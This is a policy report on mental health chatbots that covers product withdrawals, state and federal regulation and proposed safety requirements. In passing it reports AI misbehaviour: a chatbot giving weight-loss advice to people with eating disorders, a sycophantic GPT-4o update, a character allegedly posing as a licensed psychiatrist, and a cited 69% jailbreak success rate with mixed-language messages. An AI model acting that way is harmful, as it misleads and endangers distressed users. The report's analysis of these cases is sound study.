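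Removing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o without warning. Many users protested, and some wrote about the loss as they would about a friend's death or a breakup. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which for a service of ChatGPT's size is hundreds of thousands of people.

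The users' posts show that some of them were in real distress, but not how many or for how long. OpenAI faces an awkward choice because the warmth that made people miss GPT-4o may also have made it dangerous for some of them.

### Character.AI: closed to minors, then up for sale

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. The company was facing several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025). Until the ban took effect, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day. After that, they could still make images and read their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force from 25 November.

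Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Law360 reported that the company's debts exceeded $50 million (*Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

The lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy but were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company's highest monthly revenue would have covered only about half of a typical month's computing in 2025, before legal fees and salaries. According to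 Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company says the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Character.AI stopped developing its own foundation models to save money and instead adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A new model can change how a character talks, so users may lose something they valued even if the company never announces a closure.

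Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the Character.ai platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Both sales need court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move to the new owner so that adults can carry on as before, but minors' accounts and data would not move. Teenagers may therefore soon lose the old conversations that the 2025 restriction let them keep.

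### The cases side by side

| Product | Trigger | Who noticed | How quickly | What users were left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Weight-loss advice | A member of the public | Under 24 hours after her screenshots, 7 months after an earlier complaint | Web resources; the helpline was closing too |
| Woebot | Cost of authorisation, by its founder's account | The company | 2 months' notice | A copy of their chats |
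| Yara AI | Safety doubts and lack of money | The founders | 4 months after the money ran out | Free safety templates for other chatbots |
| GPT-4o update | Sycophancy | Users | 3 days | The previous version |
| GPT-4o itself | Newer models | The company | 2 weeks' notice, after a reprieve of 6 months | Newer models |
| Character.AI for minors | Lawsuits and regulators | Families and officials | 4 weeks' notice, a year after the Garcia lawsuit | Old chats and image tools |
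| Character.AI as a whole | Heavy losses | The company | Sale planned within 3 months of the filing | Service continues for now |

Outsiders noticed the problem in all three cases where a chatbot's behaviour triggered the withdrawal. NEDA and OpenAI acted within days of the evidence becoming public, perhaps because anyone could read the screenshots and judge for themselves. The allegations against Character.AI took much longer to have an effect. They concerned months of private conversation, and the company disputed legal responsibility.

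### Why good evidence did not keep products open

Tessa and Woebot were withdrawn even though they had stronger evidence of benefit than most of their competitors. A trial can show that a product works, but the vendor must still pay for regulatory clearance, and later changes to the product can still harm users. A general assistant that makes no medical claims avoids most of the cost of trials and clearance. ChatGPT, for example, had reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone had tested whether it relieves depression.

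These cases do not show that testing makes a product more likely to close. Yara had little supporting evidence and also failed, while Wysa and Limbic Access have been evaluated in trials or studies and are still used in the English health service. Products also disappear with little publicity. When Common Sense Media tested therapy apps for teenagers, it found serious shortcomings in some but could not rate them because they were no longer available to download.

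That review, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, also found that two apps provided by schools, Alongside and Sonar, took a safer approach. In simulated crises, both had a trained person phone the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Such human backup is expensive and may be easier to sustain when an institution pays. But institutional customers don't guarantee that a product will survive, since Woebot also had partnerships with health systems.

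### When losing a chatbot does harm

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Character.AI's restriction on minors but warned that some children might be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they lost a chatbot companion too abruptly. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quotes her as saying a child may feel as if a best friend or boyfriend "just died". She asked California's health department to warn parents, but the department did not tell KQED whether it would.

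There is little evidence that losing access to a chatbot causes harm. KQED mentions the 14-year-old in the Garcia case, who became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment. She later saw his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. But he had been in trouble at school and had already spent months talking to the chatbot, so his death can't tell us what effect losing it had. No study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost access in November 2025.

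Companies that shut down companion chatbots recognise that users become attached to them. Wilkins's *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy* reports that the founders of one such app, Dot, acknowledge that many users will lose "a friend, confidante, and companion". This differs from losing a human friend in that the company knows the date in advance and can prepare people for the loss.

The teenagers most attached to a chatbot are the most likely to suffer from losing it, but they may also be at the greatest risk if they keep it. This is a reason to withdraw a dangerous companion gradually rather than leave it in place. Character.AI cut daily use first, gave about four weeks' notice and listed other sources of support. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that this was better than stopping overnight but still too fast, and that the company should have connected distressed teenagers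 with clinicians.

How quickly a company should withdraw a chatbot also depends on what is wrong with it. When a chatbot gives dieting advice to people with eating disorders, every extra day exposes more of them to that advice, and few are likely to miss a question-and-answer feature. When the problem is that users have become attached over months, a few more weeks with strict limits may do less harm than a sudden end. A company could test this by randomly assigning attached users to a shorter or longer phase-out and asking both groups about distress, sleep and suicidal thoughts, with clinicians available throughout.

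## How have regulators and legislators responded?

The strictest rules apply to chatbots that offer to treat mental illness, and many of them don't cover general assistants that people use for the same purpose. In the United States, a chatbot can fall under medical-device law if its maker intends it to treat an illness, licensing law if it offers therapy, or newer safety laws if it acts as a companion. Most of the licensing and companion laws date from 2025 and 2026, and there is little evidence yet on whether they make people safer.

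### Medical-device law

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The definition includes products that increase patients' access to mental health professionals.

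Whether a chatbot needs the FDA's authorisation depends partly on how it is marketed. A company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for major depression needs authorisation before selling it. A company that offers the same chatbot for everyday stress can probably start selling at once, because the FDA does not enforce its device rules against low-risk wellness products. The agency can also consider a product's design and distribution, but marketing is the easiest of the three for a company to change.

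Ash is a difficult case because Slingshot AI calls it a wellbeing app, yet the company's study followed people with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records opposing views on such products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot said that well-designed wellness chatbots can remain low risk under existing guidance, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called the distinction between wellness tools and devices flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

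Zuckerman is right about the users, as Yara's founders found. But if the way people use a product determined whether it was a medical device, ChatGPT would be one, and the FDA would have to review a product that people mostly use for other purposes.

#### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA's committee of outside experts met on 6 November 2025. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding widely available generative AI tools from the discussion, which left out the chatbots that most people use. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

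The FDA asked the committee to imagine a language model that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could shorten waits and identify people who needed more care. They wanted trials with stronger comparisons than a waiting list, few exclusions, and measures of daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot missed signs of danger, and they wanted clinicians to supervise the first tests. Clinicians supervised Therabot's trial, but it compared the chatbot with a waiting list.

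The committee was much more worried about selling the same product without a prescription. Members would consider this only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed, and only if the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. A chatbot that diagnosed people itself would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which members believed AI could not yet do reliably. They considered a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions the riskiest. They wanted large separate trials and continuous clinician oversight for patients aged 21 or under.

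Frequent updates are a problem for any system that approves one version of a product. The FDA can accept a "predetermined change control plan", in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, suggested that developers test their models continuously while the FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine changes in a model's behaviour before authorising it, and warned that companies might use authorisation to defend themselves against injured customers. Both proposals address the failure of the Tessa chatbot, in which a new feature gave untested advice.

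#### What has followed

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper seeking comments on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treats depression at home with no clinician would rank high on both measures, while a program that drafts a therapist's notes would rank much lower on independence. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

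*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 but still contained no generative product for a mental health condition. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, but the program is not a chatbot.

Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told the committee that insurers favour FDA-cleared prescription products and do not yet cover standalone chatbots. A company that avoids FDA review therefore saves the cost of trials but has to find customers who will pay out of pocket.

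The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from a product's purpose. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a condition, and on how much its software does. An online leaflet about depression would not count, but a program that tailors treatment to a patient's answers probably would. Limbic Access is certified as a device. Ash's withdrawal from Britain suggests that a wellness label does not remove all legal risk.

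### Professional licensing

Licensing law governs who may provide therapy, regardless of whether the therapy works. States already punish people who practise without a licence, and several have extended this principle to AI.

#### Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The definition of therapy covers any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

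Licensed professionals can use AI for scheduling, billing, and keeping therapy notes, but they need the client's written consent if the note-keeping involves recording or transcribing a session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, or produce treatment plans that no professional reviews.

The act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states." Read literally, this could stop a psychologist from using software that flags suicidal messages between sessions, even though the law is meant to protect patients. The restriction does not seem to apply to psychiatrists, because the act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

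Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as one violation for a chatbot. For a company with 1,000 users in the state, the maximum fine would be $10,000 if the whole service counted as one violation and $10 million if each user counted as a separate one.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The self-help exemption is the most important for chatbots. Comforting a distressed user could count as an attempt to "improve" mental health, but OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT does not purport to offer therapy. A company whose chatbot is built around CBT would find this harder to argue. The act has no exemption for clinical trials or for products that the FDA has authorised.

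#### Nevada

Nevada's law took effect a month earlier. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI providers from stating or implying that a system can provide professional mental health care, or that any part of it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it.

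The words "specifically programmed" leave most general assistants outside the second rule, since their developers built them for many purposes. It is less clear whether the rule covers an assistant that has been trained extensively on how to respond to depression. A cautious company might do less of this training to avoid being covered by the law, although better training could protect its users.

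The law also bars clinicians from using AI in providing care directly to a patient, though they may use it for administrative tasks. Licensing boards can discipline clinicians who break this rule. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

Under Nevada's law, AI providers face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. The law permits administrative tools for clinicians and self-help products that do not claim to provide professional care. Like the Illinois act, it has no exemption for trials, so a university that tested an unsupervised therapy chatbot on Nevadans could be breaking the law.

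One part of the Nevada law does address people who will use chatbots anyway, by requiring the state to publish advice on how to find care, how to get free help in a crisis, and how people with mental health problems should use AI.

#### The states that followed

Five more states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The table also includes Utah, which allows mental health chatbots but regulates them.

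| State | In force | What companies may not do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Sell or share what users type, or use it to target ads | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offer AI programmed for mental health care, or claim it can provide such care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offer AI therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Up to $10,000 per violation |
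| Vermont | June 2026 | Offer AI mental health services that no professional provides | State and private lawsuits |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Offer AI therapy that no licensed professional conducts | No set fine |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Claim that AI can act as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, private lawsuits |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offer AI therapy that no licensed professional provides | Unfair trade practices law |
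| Colorado | August 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed therapist | Consumer protection law |

Becker's reports that Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027, while *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) gives June 2026. The state also passed a separate law on companion chatbots that takes effect in 2027, so Becker's may have confused the two laws.

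Lists of states with "bans" disagree because they count different things. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes every state in the table except Utah. Moen counts six laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah's but not Maine's or Colorado's. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) names eight states, including Delaware. A list could also include Nebraska, whose law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and stops them from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

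Five of these states, Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, restrict AI therapy itself. Tennessee's law restricts only how developers describe a system, which they may not represent as "able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). A company could therefore offer a therapy chatbot in Tennessee if it presented the chatbot as a supportive friend.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) restricts what companies claim about AI chatbots, including claims that chats are as confidential as therapy. It also bars psychotherapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients unless the therapist takes part in real time. Becker's writes that Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots, but the bill contains no general ban on offering them. It exempts wellness tools, such as those for journaling, coaching and safety planning,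 if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they do not replace clinical care.

Colorado also exempts some FDA-authorised products, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. An authorised treatment for depression would therefore seem not to qualify, although this kind of product has the strongest claim to an exemption.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) deals with evidence better. It allows studies approved by an ethics board, and it lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised products if they review and approve the services. A chatbot could therefore move from a trial to authorisation and then to patients without a change in state law. According to the law firm Orrick, Maine's law also exempts both approved research and interventions authorised by certain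 federal health agencies.

California nearly joined these states. In September, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set* that Senator Steve Padilla's bill would let AI support clinicians and handle administrative work but not practise psychotherapy. The governor vetoed the bill, according to Moen.

#### Lawsuits over unlicensed practice

Some plaintiffs are using older licensing laws against chatbots. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. PPC Land's *vermont bans ai only therapy and tightens data broker rules* calls this the first known case of a state medical licensing authority using its professional practice law against an AI platform over a chatbot's conduct.

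The main issue in such a case is the false claim to be licensed, so the state can avoid much of the difficulty families face in proving that a chatbot caused a death. The company could argue that a character on an entertainment platform is fiction, but that defence is weaker if a user in distress could reasonably have believed the character was licensed.

Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, and that the advice led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. This theory is broader, because if personal advice alone can amount to unlicensed practice, a general assistant could break the law without claiming to be a doctor. A court would then have to distinguish medical advice from the health information in websites and books, which is difficult when the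 software tailors every answer to the user.

### Duties on companion and general chatbots

Companion laws let companies offer chatbots but require safeguards. Twelve states had passed one by September 2026. According to Tobey and colleagues, those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

#### New York and California

Since November 2025, New York law has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

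California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have and publish a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users they know are minors, they must by default provide a reminder every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

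From July 2027, operators must also send California an annual report with the number of crisis referrals they issued and a description of their protocols. A rising count could mean that more users are in danger, that the detector has become more sensitive, or that the company has more users. The reports don't have to include how many people contacted a crisis service, so they won't show whether the referrals worked.

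#### Which chatbots count as companions

New York's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and maintain a relationship over time. Character.AI fits both definitions. A general assistant with a memory and a warm manner might also fit them, but its developer could argue that it isn't meant for companionship.

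Tobey and colleagues explain that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are worded more broadly and cover chatbots that simulate human conversation. General assistants are much more likely to fall under these laws. Every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots for business purposes or narrow functions.

Companies try to influence the definitions because the wording matters. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. They may have good reasons to resist rules that don't suit an all-purpose tool, but an exemption based on what a product is called would leave out much of the emotional support people get from AI.

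#### How the safeguards differ

Crisis protocols are the most consistent requirement. All 12 laws require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps when the signs are severe or repeated. Oregon's law requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide how to help a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources. In the Raine case, a user allegedly kept expressing such thoughts while ChatGPT showed crisis resources many times and continued the conversation.

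Disclosure is also universal, but is a weak safeguard on its own. People who confide in ChatGPT generally know it is a machine, and some prefer it for that reason. At the FDA's meeting, committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems do.

Ten of the 12 laws have extra protections for minors, usually including limits on sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Most apply only when the company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. Colorado requires companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this in some cases. Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if they could foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services,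 with narrow exceptions. This standard is hard to meet because, with enough effort, a tester can get almost any language model to produce a harmful reply.

Utah's law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before use, after seven days without use, and whenever a user asks. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defence against some claims, which gives companies a reason to write down their procedures before something goes wrong. The law also bans selling what users type, a risk that most crisis rules do not cover.

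#### Federal action

The United States had no federal law on AI therapy as of October 2026, according to Moen, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 state chatbot bills for 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025 by ordering Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law. They could still produce better evidence than a family's lawsuit, because each company must answer questions about all its young users rather than just one.

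### Rules outside the United States

The European Union also regulates treatment software according to its intended purpose. Its AI Act adds rules that cover other chatbots. Since August 2026, developers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age or disability. The ban applies only if a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That would be hard to prove against a chatbot that is merely too agreeable.

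Italy acted against Replika under data protection law. In February 2023 its regulator ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly for lacking an adequate legal basis for using people's data and effective age checks. Data protection law let the regulator act without deciding whether Replika was a medical device or had injured anyone. But a company could correct these failings without making its chatbot's replies to distressed adults any safer.

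In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also included a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

Having a person take over the chat would put users in contact with someone instead of only referring them, but it requires a large staff. OpenAI's estimates suggest that at least 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a service of that size spent 15 minutes on each of them, it would need about 9,400 people working 40 hours a week, before counting false alarms. Some users would also stop mentioning suicide if they knew the company would call their family.

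Australia has concentrated on children. Since March 2026, industry codes enforceable by its eSafety regulator have covered AI companions. The codes require age checks to keep children away from sexual material and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but these checks do not protect vulnerable adults. Companies that ignore an order to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

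### Do bans protect people or only move them?

Supporters of the new licensing laws argue that a person in distress should not have to test an unproven product. State senator Judy Amabile, who sponsored Colorado's law, cited lawsuits over deaths and said that chatbots must not replace qualified professionals, according to Colorado House Democrats. Most trials monitored harm poorly, which gives her view some support.

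Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Researchers don't know enough about safety to support that claim, but the concern about access is reasonable because many people must choose between a chatbot and no care at all. Jacobson urged the FDA to support purpose-built chatbots, given how many people already use unregulated language models.

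The deaths that Amabile cited also weaken the case for these particular laws. The best-known lawsuits concern ChatGPT and Character.AI. A ban that applies only to products offering therapy would remove a purpose-built chatbot with crisis checks, but it could leave ChatGPT and Character.AI available if they don't claim to offer therapy.

Whether such a ban reduces harm depends on how many people switch. Suppose a purpose-built chatbot harms a share p of its users, a general assistant would harm a share q of the same people, and a share s of them switch to it after the ban. If the others come to no harm, the ban reduces harm when

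s × q < p, or s < p ÷ q

If the assistant is twice as risky as the banned chatbot, the ban helps only if fewer than half of users switch to the assistant. If the two are equally risky, the ban helps as long as some users stop using chatbots altogether. This calculation favors the ban because it leaves out the benefits users lose and the danger to those left without support.

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Slingshot's comparison of Ash with GPT-5.2 covered only replies to test prompts, and Kuta's trial of ChatGPT against a specialised chatbot was too small to show which is better. Users can easily switch between chatbots in any case.

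The evidence of compliance comes mainly from companies' reactions. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded the app Ash got a message urging them to email their legislators and saying that the law had banned Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Another app, Earkick, changed its description of its chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Yara's founders said that the Illinois law had made it harder to attract investors. The law evidently affected companies, but relabeling a chatbot does not make it safer, and no study appears to have measured the law's effect on users.

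Researchers could compare states with and without bans, before and after the laws took effect. They would need to ask residents which chatbots they use, whether they have started therapy, and how often they have needed emergency care. Existing national surveys are too small for this. A survey of 1,000 Americans includes about 40 people from Illinois, few of whom will have used a therapy app. Recruiting a therapy app's former users directly would work better, ideally with help from a company that had to block them.

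Until such evidence exists, Vermont's approach has a clear advantage over those of Illinois and Nevada. It keeps untested AI therapy off the open market but allows ethics-approved trials and lets products that pass FDA review reach patients. It does not prevent substitution, because people in Vermont can still describe the same symptoms to ChatGPT.

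## What should general assistants be required to do?

General assistants should have to meet safety requirements for mental health even if their makers say the products aren't meant for therapy, because people in distress use them anyway. The trials, audits, lawsuits and withdrawn products support eight requirements. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and a few partly conflict with each other.

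### Eight requirements

| Requirement | Main evidence | Strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle crises over whole conversations | Models fail more often in long tests; chats quoted in the Raine case | Strong that long chats go wrong more; unknown whether fixes save lives | Sensitive records; more false alarms |
| Avoid reinforcing delusions | Case reports, patient records, chat logs | Moderate; the chatbots' causal role is unclear | Replies that can feel cold or argumentative |
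| Claim no licence | Characters that allegedly posed as clinicians | Strong that the claim is false; little on how much harm it does | Almost none |
| Respond safely to withdrawal and overdose | Known medical danger; simulated alcohol counselling | Strong on the danger, weak on how assistants respond | Clinicians' time; some needless emergency advice |
| Limit dependence | Four-week ChatGPT trial; user interviews | Weak; heavy use and loneliness go together, but the cause is unclear | Less comfort for people who have little else |
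| Protect minors | Lawsuits; tests with teenagers' accounts | Moderate | Age checks; less privacy for teenagers |
| Retest after every model change | Tessa's upgrade; the GPT-4o update | Strong | Slower releases |
| Monitor real use and report incidents | Trials too small for rare harms; missed cases in the Ash audit | Strong as a way to find harm | Reviewers' time; users' privacy |

Responding well to one plain statement of suicidal intent is now an easy requirement to meet. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The longer conversations also varied more in severity, so length may not explain the whole gap.

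Safety measures for someone who talks to an assistant every night need to cover more than one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI says this work improved safe responses by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm that ran across several conversations. It does not give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

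Crisis tests should also cover every language in which a company offers its assistant. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attempts to defeat models' safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when messages mixed languages.

Training a model to agree less with delusions can make it less warm. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially towards users who disclosed vulnerability. Anthropic had its models take over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive. Developers therefore need to test both whether a model agrees with delusions and whether it lectures people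 whose beliefs are merely unusual.

The ban on claiming a licence is the easiest requirement to meet, because an assistant can be just as useful without posing as a psychiatrist. It should still be allowed to play one in fiction, but it should drop the role once the user seems to want real care.

Withdrawal and overdose have received the least attention. The simulated alcohol counselling did not test how chatbots respond to an overdose, and the mental health policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google focus on suicide and self-harm. At a minimum, an assistant should recognise that suddenly stopping heavy drinking, or using opioids after a break, can be an emergency. It should ask about symptoms, send people in danger to emergency services and refer questions about medication to a clinician.

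To limit dependence, the American Psychological Association (APA) wants developers to add reminders to take breaks, make chatbots seem less human and limit their memory, so that users do not feel they are in a continuous relationship. But limiting memory makes it harder to spot danger that builds over weeks. OpenAI's approach suggests a way to limit memory and still spot such danger, because it keeps safety summaries separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT, stores them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. The summaries can contain mistakes, as they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, and a false note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect later replies without the user knowing why.

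Retesting helps only if a bad result can stop a release. Vecchione and colleagues point out that, before the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, OpenAI had not treated sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Automated tests are inexpensive enough to repeat for every update, including those that change instructions or memory but not the model itself.

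For products already in use, the APA recommends that people regularly audit a representative sample of conversations. It also wants independent researchers to have access to companies' data. Incident reports should include both the number of failures and the number of conversations checked, since closer checking finds more harm.

### Three views of the assistant's role

Companies and professional bodies disagree about how much emotional support an assistant should offer in the first place.

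#### Decline therapeutic roles

The APA comes closest to this view. It advises people not to replace a qualified provider with a chatbot, but accepts chatbots as an addition to ongoing therapy. A later APA guide, summarised in eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, allows uses such as organising thoughts and preparing for appointments. An assistant that followed this advice could still discuss feelings, but would decline to act as a therapist.

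Common Sense Media says teenagers should not use Claude for emotional support at all. It argues that an all-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone for help.

The best argument for declining is that therapy involves duties as well as skilful conversation. A licensed therapist has clinical training, answers to a state board and must act on some signs of danger. A warm chatbot can give people the feeling of a relationship with a therapist without any of those obligations. The APA also notes that studies suggesting benefits from mental health chatbots did not test general assistants. One small trial has since compared ChatGPT with a therapy chatbot, but its results were largely inconclusive.

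This argument is weaker where no therapist is available. The APA acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people, such as those in unsafe homes.

#### Give competent support

OpenAI holds the opposite view, at least for everyday distress. It describes ChatGPT as a potential "supportive space" where people can process their feelings before turning to friends, family or a professional. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists supporting users in mental health discussions among the defaults in the company's published rules for model behaviour. In 2025 the company was considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT.

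The strongest argument for having general assistants offer support is that refusing users does not give them access to a therapist. One person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues wanted a person to talk to but had nobody, and did not want anyone else to be in that position. If such people will confide in an assistant whatever its maker intends, training it to respond well is safer than leaving its replies to chance.

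OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer this view, because it benefits when people use ChatGPT more. Better support could attract people who would otherwise have called a friend. Vecchione and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should look at design and business incentives, not just at replies in a crisis. For instance, a company could answer every suicidal message well and still reward its product team for keeping lonely users online.

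#### Meet a graded standard

A graded standard would require more of a company as its claims and number of users grow. The APA supports something close to this in its advice to policymakers. It wants evidence-based standards for each category of tool, regardless of what the maker intends the tool for.

Claims matter because they change what people rely on. A company that says its chatbot treats depression should have to show in a trial that it does. Reach matters because of simple arithmetic:

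people failed = people at risk × failure rate

If an app has 10,000 weekly users, 1% of them are at risk, and it fails 1% of those, it fails one person a week. At the same failure rate, ChatGPT would fail 15,000 of the 1.5 million weekly users who may show signs of suicidal planning. A small developer and OpenAI could run the same tests before release, but OpenAI should have to find and fix much rarer faults afterwards.

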